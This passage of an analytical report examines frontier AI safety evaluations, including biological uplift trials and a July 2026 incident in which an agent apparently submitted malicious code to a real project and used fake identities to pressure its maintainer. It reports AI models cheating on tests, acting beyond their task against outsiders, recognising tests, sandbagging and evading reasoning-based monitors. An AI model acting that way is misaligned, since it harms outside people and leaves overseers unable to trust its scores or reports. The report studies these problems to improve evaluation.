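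Timing is the biggest obstacle to using these trials before a release. Companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it, which is too short for an eight-week trial. Developers launched four new frontier models during Active Site's trial. Participants could use GPT-5 only from day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 only from day 35. The results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last session. By then, people were already using newer models.

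METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. This could work for a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial gives a worrying result, but not for a model whose weights have been published.

### Can faster tests predict the result?

Question sets are the quickest substitute for trials, but so far they have been a poor guide to what novices can do with a model's help. OpenAI's o3, which outperformed most virologists on troubleshooting questions, was among the models that Active Site's participants used. Models have also quickly reached near-maximum scores on most public multiple-choice tests for biological risk, according to the research group Epoch AI.

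Expert forecasts of the trial are no more reliable. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the three core tasks with the internet and 27% with models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while superforecasters expected 8% and 16%.

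In the same survey, forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. They raised it to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 5% of people succeeded with the internet and 25% with models. Their estimate only roughly doubled for a fivefold gain in the laboratory, presumably because an attacker also needs materials and a motive. A trial with 50 people per group would have a good chance of detecting a gain that large.

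Short written trials take days, and because they involve real people, they capture some of the difficulty of using a model. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain in accuracy, while Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on laboratory tasks. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a fixed discount can't convert one figure into the other.

Two newer approaches stay closer to laboratory work. Researchers can give a new model the questions that participants asked in past trials and have experts check its advice, which would take much less time than a new trial. But real participants would have reacted to the new answers and asked different questions, so this tests the quality of the advice and not what people do with it. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced a set of 100 tasks based on raw data from routine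 experiments, including ambiguous images and conflicting observations. These tasks should resemble a novice's problems more closely than exam questions do, but they test an AI agent working by itself.

To find out whether any of these tests predicts uplift, researchers need several models that each have a test score and a laboratory result. Active Site let participants switch freely between models, so its trial provides only one combined result. Future trials could give each model its own group of participants and compare all of these groups with the same internet group. If the expected effect were a rise from 10% to 20%, testing three models this way would take about 800 people.

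## When the model or the test setting distorts the result

By 2026 evaluators had plenty of evidence that a model can get a capability score without doing the task, or behave differently in a test than it would elsewhere. In either case the result isn't useful. Four separate problems can look like a model "gaming" its test, but each distorts the result in a different way.

| Problem | Effect on the result | What would reveal it |
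|---|---|---|
| Cheating: the model breaks the task's rules to get a score | Capability looks too high | Transcripts, and a lower score once testers have closed the shortcut |
| Acting outside the task: the model does things nobody asked for, sometimes to real people | The score may change little, but outsiders may come to harm and later runs may no longer be independent | Network records, transcripts and reports from outsiders |
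| Evaluation awareness: the model recognises a test | Behaviour usually looks too good | The model's reasoning, its answers to questions about the task, and different behaviour when testers remove the clues |
| Sandbagging: the model underperforms deliberately | Capability looks too low | A jump in the score after a little training on the task |

Sandbagging also differs from ordinary under-elicitation, in which poor prompts or a small budget hold the score down.

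### Cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that a model uses as a shortcut to its goal. Hacking tests need clear limits because the model is supposed to break into the target. In the institute's tests, some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

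The institute used another language model to check each run's reasoning and actions. The Decoder reports cheating attempts in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The true rates are probably higher, because the monitor misses some attempts. The order of the three OpenAI models is uncertain, since GPT-5.4's true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 17%. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, so UK AISI thinks the way developers train a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

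These rates count attempts to cheat, and most of the harm so far has been lost time for evaluators. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated its published scores. Cheating did, however, significantly affect METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

When evaluators find cheating, they have to decide how to count it. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, passes 13 by cheating and fails the rest. Its score is 63% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 57% if the evaluator leaves those runs out. Any of these scores could be misleading, because a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without it. The best solution is to close the shortcut and repeat the 13 runs. If there isn't time before the release, the evaluator should report both 50% and 63%.

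Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

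In one case that foreshadowed what came later, a configuration error had made a task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. It did no damage, but its actions had spread beyond the test network.

### The incident of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs with seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Nine of the ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35.

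In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence that the run caused harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents had begun acting against outsiders three days earlier.

UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the agents had not broken out of anything. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because that had seemed unnecessary with models trained to behave well.

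Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in 21% of its runs, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so in ordinary use, partly because customers would not get the model in this form. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made it appear that no permitted solution existed, which may have made the agent more likely to try forbidden ones. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

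The nine runs were not fully independent either. One agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. The runs may therefore represent fewer than nine separate decisions to go outside the task. Anyone using them to measure hacking ability would also have to work out how much of each agent's progress was its own.

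In August, UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. The model had called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe they were fictional, the incident would be weak evidence about how it treats real people.

### Replaying the incident

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to answer this by restarting the run just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They gave the model a summary of its earlier work and replaced the internet with a simulator, so that nothing it did could affect anyone. They then added to the summary up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

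With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

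A simple mistake about the maintainer therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Mythos 5 gave reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated, but many were bad. For example, it treated signs that the project used an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human developers use one. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task.

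The gap between a model's answers and its actions depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison answered yes in situations where they often attacked anyway. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. An evaluator who relies on interviewing a model should therefore try several questions and give more weight to what the model does than to how it answers.

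Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside the institute's findings in October. The company concluded that its model had engaged in severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). Developers rarely publish such harsh verdicts on their own products, which makes this one more credible. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

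To find out whether the behaviour occurred in more than one run, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
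| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros at the bottom are not equally reassuring. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might attack if the attack were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs. Opus 5.5 has the best record, since it never attacked and mostly had the right reasons, but it may have recognised the test.

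### Recognising a test

Models can pick up clues that testers did not mean to leave. In April 2026, UK AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

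Järviniemi and colleagues measured evaluation awareness by searching the models' reasoning for signs that a model suspected a test of its behaviour, and by asking each model afterwards what the exercise was for. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs but identified the purpose 45% of the time when asked. The 2% figure may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and the 45% figure may overstate how often the model had the purpose in mind during the task, because being asked can prompt it to look for one.

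They also measured whether a model believed that its surroundings were fake. This is easy to confuse with the belief that someone is judging its conduct, which may make a model behave better than usual, so that the test understates the danger. A model that thinks the people and websites are imaginary may instead do things it would not do to real ones, in which case the test overstates the danger.

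GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. The results were in fact fabricated, so Astra's 32% attack rate is hard to apply to the real world. The attacks still broke its instructions, whether or not the victims existed.

The newer Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that their behaviour was being tested, and they attacked far less. Opus 5.5 attempted no attacks in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and typical of real use, we could be 95% confident that its true attack rate is below about 1%. But if it had behaved well in 270 of them because it recognised the test, only the other 30 would be informative, and the upper bound would rise to almost 10%.

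Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better training rather than awareness. Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

To settle whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts the result, evaluators can make the model less aware and run the test again. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. The model's system card reports that misaligned behaviour became moderately more common in some cases, so awareness had made that model's results look somewhat better than they should have. Evaluators need to repeat the experiment for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, because a result for one model doesn't carry over to its successors.

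### Underperforming on purpose

O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model that recognises a capability test might also do badly on purpose. A model that does this, known as sandbagging, can give exactly the same answers as a weak one. Sandbagging would be especially dangerous before a release, because a low score allows a developer to use lighter safeguards.

UK AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, published in December 2025. One team trained some models to underperform, and another tried to identify them. Methods that relied only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Reading the models' internal calculations was more promising but still unreliable.

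Extra training worked best, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. The training sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters to someone investigating a model's honesty but much less to someone judging its capabilities, who wants the higher score either way.

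The method has two limits. Testers need to show the model correct answers, which they may not have for a problem that no expert has solved. The models in the study had also been trained to underperform, so a model that learned to underperform on its own might respond differently. Even so, a developer that relies on a low score to show that its model is safe should first let outside testers train the model a little. This requires fine-tuning access, which many evaluators don't get.

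### Realism against containment

After the July incident, UK AISI required changes to internet access, monitoring and test design before resuming the cyber tests it had paused. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its testing. Internet access now needs a specific justification, and the institute is adding checks that each task has a permitted solution.

Other organisations had similar incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while mistakes had connected Anthropic's and Meta's tests to the internet. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure was a lack of monitoring. That seems right for the agents' actions in July, which continued for days. But an alarm raised afterwards does not protect the first person an agent contacts, so monitoring must also be able to block actions.

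The simplest protection is to cut off the internet, but an agent without its usual tools may score too low. A closed network may also look artificial, which makes the model more likely to recognise the test or treat its targets as imaginary. Full access avoids both problems, but it exposes people outside the test to the agent, such as the maintainer in July, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment.

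A more accurate score doesn't justify that. Evaluators can recover much of the realism with local copies of software libraries, a short list of approved websites, and simulated people. They can then measure how much the restrictions reduce performance by comparing contained runs with closely supervised runs that have wider access. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50% would take about 385 runs of each kind. At $10 a run, the price of a typical short hacking task with a large budget, all 770 runs would cost about $7,700.

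It would also help to test what a model can do separately from whether it respects limits that nobody has spelled out. In a capability test, the evaluator can state the limits clearly and block anything beyond them. Testing whether a model respects unstated limits requires leaving them unstated, which the evaluator should do only where every person and system is simulated. The July runs combined unstated limits with open internet access.

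### Which remedies work

Reading transcripts is the most widely useful remedy because it can reveal both cheating and actions outside the task, but a search can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found only in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts, and Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic found no others as serious.

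That is reassuring about obvious cases, but a reviewer who follows a model's reasoning may accept its justifications. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's own monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning had justified what it did. One solution is to show a second reviewer only the actions. Records that the model doesn't write are even better. Network monitoring, not the agents' transcripts, first alerted UK AISI in July. Such records will matter more if reasoning becomes less informative, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are already weakening.

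More realistic tasks reduce evaluation awareness by removing clues, but testers have to keep improving them as models get better at noticing. Testers can check their progress by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found a model stating or reasoning that it was in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. If the rate in a test is many times higher, the model can probably tell the test from ordinary work. Even the low rate is a concern, because the model was wrong in those cases, and a model that treats real people as imaginary may harm them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model says its surroundings are fake.

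Access to a model's internals gives testers the most direct way to deal with awareness and sandbagging, because they can change patterns inside the model and see whether its behaviour changes. This remedy also depends most on the developer's cooperation. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at concealment, so methods that rely on what a model writes would become less dependable. Internal methods are still new, though, and suppressing one pattern can affect others. If a model misbehaves more after such a change, testers need to repeat the experiment with an unrelated pattern to check that they haven't just damaged the model.

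Watching a model in actual use avoids the artificial test setting. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before using it more widely as an agent inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues from this that control should depend less on testing before deployment and more on releasing models in stages and watching them closely.

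The argument is persuasive for long tasks, which testers can't reproduce in a day. But OpenAI's Hugging Face incident happened during internal testing, so the first stage needs the same limits on internet access as a dangerous test. Staff may also use a model for different work than customers will, so a month of internal use without incident is little evidence of whether customers could use it for weapons or fraud.

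## From mixed evidence to a release decision

A developer approaching a release may have a low score on a question set, one dangerous answer that a red team got from the model, and a trial too small to be conclusive. These results measure different things and can't be averaged, so assessors write an argument that states what they believe about the risk and which evidence supports each step.

### Building the argument

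Engineers in industries such as nuclear power call this kind of argument a safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions, makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. A third is that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if the models were misaligned in this way. Anthropic also lists limitations, such as the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, which may catch errors but is hardly independent, since Claude is Anthropic's own model.

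The document is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Numbering the claims lets a critic dispute one and work out what else depends on it.

That dependence can matter more than any single claim. Suppose assessors put the chance of severe, unnoticed misalignment at 5%, and the chance that safeguards would fail to contain it at 30%. If the two were independent, the combined risk would be 1.5%. But a model that can detect tests could have misled both the people who tested its behaviour and those who tested the safeguards. If the safeguards would fail 80% of the time when severe misalignment has gone unnoticed, the risk is 4%. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. An assessor can apply the same idea to the argument for release by asking whether one mistaken assumption would undermine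 several claims.

Results that seem to conflict often measure different things. For example, a model might do badly on virology questions, give a red team a correct protocol once in 40 attempts, and show no significant benefit in a trial with 30 novices. The red team's result shows that the model can produce the protocol, whatever its average score, and a trial that small could easily miss a doubling of the novices' success rate, so assessors should not count this as two results against one. They should write that the model can supply the protocol and that its effect on novices is unknown. If they use expert opinion to estimate that effect, they should label it as opinion.

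### What readers need to check the argument

In its guidance for evaluators, the Canadian government department ISED asks them to describe a test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost every result, since a model that answers 87 of 100 questions correctly may be no better than one that answers 83.

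Publishing some details of an evaluation would help an attacker or let developers train on the test, so ISED suggests different versions of the report for different readers. The public version might explain how evaluators built and validated a set of weapons questions, perhaps with invented examples. A government institute would see more, and the developer would be told the flaws it has to fix.

Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs they examined had a result from only one party, so readers usually have no second result to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Those cases may not be typical, but they are a good reason not to base a release decision on one developer's result.

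Outside reviewers should also disclose the terms they worked under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the review, done for METR, was relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. This disclosure is useful, although readers would never have seen a review that Anthropic had blocked.

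### Three possible conclusions

For each dangerous capability, the assessors can reach one of three conclusions.

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Shown to be able | A success that others can reproduce, with help and tools that an attacker could also have |
| Shown to be unable | Repeated failures despite serious elicitation, on a test that reliably detects the ability in models known to have it |
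| Cannot rule out | Anything in between |

The second conclusion always applies to a particular model version, set of tools and budget. For example, Mythos Preview failed on UK AISI's industrial range, but it never reached the industrial systems, so the failure did not show that it was unable to attack them.

In most difficult cases, assessors conclude that they "cannot rule out" a capability, which gives the decision-maker very little to go on. They can do better by estimating how likely the capability was before the test and how good the test is at detecting it.

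### What a negative result is worth

Suppose assessors think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Their test detects the capability 70% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. The model passes as safe. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability:

*P(capable | negative) = (0.20 × 0.30) ÷ (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 7%*

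Among 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability, and the test would miss 60 of them. It would correctly clear 760 of the other 800. So 60 of the 820 negative results would be wrong.

If poor prompts and a small computing budget cut the detection rate to 20%, the test misses 160 of the 200 capable models. It then produces 920 negative results, of which 160, or about 17%, are wrong. The assessors learn almost nothing from a negative result, although the test report would look the same.

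| Detection rate | Probability after one negative | After two independent negatives | After one positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 0.3% | 82% |
| 70% | 7% | 2% | 78% |
| 45% | 13% | 8% | 69% |
| 20% | 17% | 15% | 50% |

A weak test has to be repeated many times to match a stronger one. It would take seven independent negative results at a 20% detection rate to lower the probability as far as one at 70%. Two tests that share a bad scaffold aren't independent, so the second lowers the probability by less than the table shows and may not lower it at all.

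Evaluators can estimate the detection rate by running the test on models they know have the capability, including some trained to hide it. The starting probability is harder to defend. It might come from earlier models or from forecasters with a good record, but somebody will dispute it. With a starting probability of 50%, a negative result on the better test would leave a 24% chance that the model has the capability. Assessors should therefore publish the result for several starting probabilities, so that readers can see whether disagreement about them affects the decision.

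### Weighing the harm against the delay

Whether a 7% or 17% chance is acceptable depends on what could happen and how much it would cost to prevent. In another invented example, releasing a capable model without extra safeguards would cause $1 billion of expected damage. Adding the safeguards would prevent 80% of that damage but delay the release by a month, which would cost the developer and its customers $100 million.

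If the chance of the capability is 7.3%, the safeguards prevent $58 million of expected damage, which is less than the cost of the delay. At 17.4%, they prevent $139 million, and the delay is worthwhile. The break-even point is 12.5%. An assessor who thinks the detection rate is as likely to be 20% as 70% should use the average, 45%, which gives a 12.6% chance of the capability, just above the break-even point.

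The developer could also run a better test before deciding. Starting from 17.4%, suppose it ran a new, independent test with a 70% detection rate, then added the safeguards if the result was positive and released the model if it was negative. Delays and damage would cost $93 million on average, compared with $135 million if it added the safeguards without testing. The better test is therefore worth up to about $42 million, far more than the cost of any test or trial described earlier.

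These figures count everyone's losses equally, which a company may not do. If the developer expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage but bore the whole cost of the delay, it would lose money by waiting even if it knew the model was dangerous. The calculation also treats $1 billion of expected damage the same whether it comes from frequent small frauds or a remote chance of an epidemic. Many people would pay more to avoid the epidemic, because nobody could reverse it.

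### The biological safeguards of 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI had warning signs but no proof when they added safeguards to their 2025 models. Virology scores were high, and the uplift in Anthropic's planning trial was just below the company's limit, but nobody had yet run a large laboratory trial.

Both companies released the models with the extra protections. That decision is easier to defend than a long delay would have been, because most customers could use the models straight away, although some biologists probably had questions refused as a result.

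Later evidence partly supports the sceptics, since Active Site's laboratory trial found no large benefit for novices. But by 2026 Anthropic had concluded that a newer model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic may have added the filters earlier than the risk from novices required, but it would have needed them within about a year anyway.

It is less clear how well the filters worked. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses an eleven-month gap in a chemical and biological classifier that the company had not noticed earlier. Anthropic raised its past estimate of the risk from known weapons, though to no higher than "low". The Next Web's headline about 133 million contractor chats with the filters off probably refers to the same gap. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous customers, but a written argument that relied on that classifier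 was wrong for most of a year, and no test of the model could have revealed the error.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. The company gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software, along with up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

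Anthropic had its own results, and AISI tested the model and called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. But AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, the journalist Quinn reported. Most outsiders couldn't test it at all. One sceptic quoted in Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* said the model "smells overhyped" and complained that it was unclear what role people had played in finding the flaws.

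In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) assembled the public evidence. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known flaw. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good, rather than with the stronger version that Glasswing partners received. Several of the first benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

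The evidence about finding new flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but spending on the search had also jumped. If the organisations searched 3.6 times as hard in May, an older model could have produced the same increase.

Evidence from individual cases was mixed. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor vulnerability and reported four false positives. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's advantage was probably more in reporting fewer false positives and better judging which flaws mattered.

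The review mostly vindicates Anthropic. An attacker needs to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and the evidence for a jump in exploitation was good. Anthropic's claim of a leap in both finding and exploiting flaws went further than the public evidence. The review can't show how many attacks the restriction prevented. GPT-5.5's release caused no cyber catastrophe, but it was the weaker model.

The restriction could only give defenders more time to repair software. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, an average frontier model would catch up around November. The rise in recorded vulnerabilities suggests that defenders used some of that time. Hiscott and colleagues report that the US government later asked Anthropic to limit access to its next models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over similar concerns.

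### How fast was Anthropic's research going?

In the third case, the danger arises inside the company. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer may produce much more capable models before anyone has worked out how to control or test them. Anthropic therefore has a threshold with two conditions, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must be plausibly due to AI.

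METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed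 this factor of 2 overall".

METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

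The evaluators had unusually good access, though they did not try the unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews between 12 August and 29 October. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) confirms that METR took no payment. AI companies do, however, give METR free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked that person's work.

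Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
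| Other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The team judged subjectively that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The figure of about two does not by itself show that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, because the baselines differ. METR compared the new rate with an average over 19 months, while the threshold uses the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, METR's 1.9 becomes about 1.6. METR acknowledged that an unusually slow earlier period could make the later increase look too large.

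Staff estimates don't settle the question either. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra argues that this is consistent with the overall rate of progress only doubling. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and new ideas get harder to find, so they might need to work ten times faster to double the rate of progress. Her model is very simple, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

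In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check it. Anthropic wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

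The reason for the redactions is credible, since a recipe for faster AI research could make the danger worse, but the redactions also suit Anthropic commercially. METR handled the problem about as well as an evaluator can, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A government institute could go further by reading the full version and stating publicly whether it supports the conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

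Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which the company had just told investors it "may imminently meet". In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

METR's criticism of the August report is therefore well supported. Some of METR's evidence came from models newer than July's, so Anthropic could not have known all of it in August. But the company already knew that a factor above two was plausible, and it left this out of the public version. An accurate sentence would have been "our best estimate is slightly below two, and we can't rule out that we have passed it".

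### Who should have to prove what

Disputes like these have led even some developers to ask for legal requirements. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes legally mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It argues that these models may have new and poorly understood capabilities, and that governments have expertise and sensitive data that companies lack. It also proposes that the law give authorities graduated powers in advance, from requesting more information or safeguards to restricting access to computing power if necessary. Separate limits would apply to AI that does AI research with little human direction.

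The case for a mandate gets stronger as competition increases, because if every company has to test, none loses ground to the others by delaying a release to do so. Microsoft has an interest in a mandate too, since a large company can afford testing more easily than a start-up can. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to limit the requirement to the few most capable models, as Microsoft suggests.

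Supporters of voluntary testing can point to METR's work at Anthropic, where Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. A company facing a legal inspection might have handed over only what the law listed and sent its lawyers to the interviews. Testing methods are also changing fast, so a law written in 2024 might have set a computing budget for hacking tests that was far too small by 2026. Companies could have complied with that law and still missed the danger.

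But Anthropic could decline requests, drop part of the assessment and redact the results, and a less willing company could have chosen not to invite anyone. A law could require a minimum level of access and reporting, let an institute set and update the test methods, and still allow companies to offer more. This would keep much of the flexibility, but companies would no longer decide whether their models are tested.

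When a test is inconclusive, precaution makes most sense if a mistake would be irreversible and the safeguard imposes little burden. The 2025 filters fit this description well, and withholding a model's weights can too, because the developer can still publish them later. But no test detects a capability every time, so a developer can never rule one out, and a rule requiring certainty would block every capable model. Precautions therefore need a condition for lifting them, such as two independent negative results from tests proven to detect the capability at least 70% of the time.

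Some people would rather wait for evidence of real harm before restricting a model. Benchmarks have often been poor predictors of what people can do with a model, Active Site's novices did worse than forecasters expected, and restrictions hold back research and weaken defences for as long as they last. Evidence from incidents would also help governments write rules that address the real problem. For frequent, limited harms such as fraud, waiting is often the better approach, because the evidence arrives quickly and victims can be compensated.

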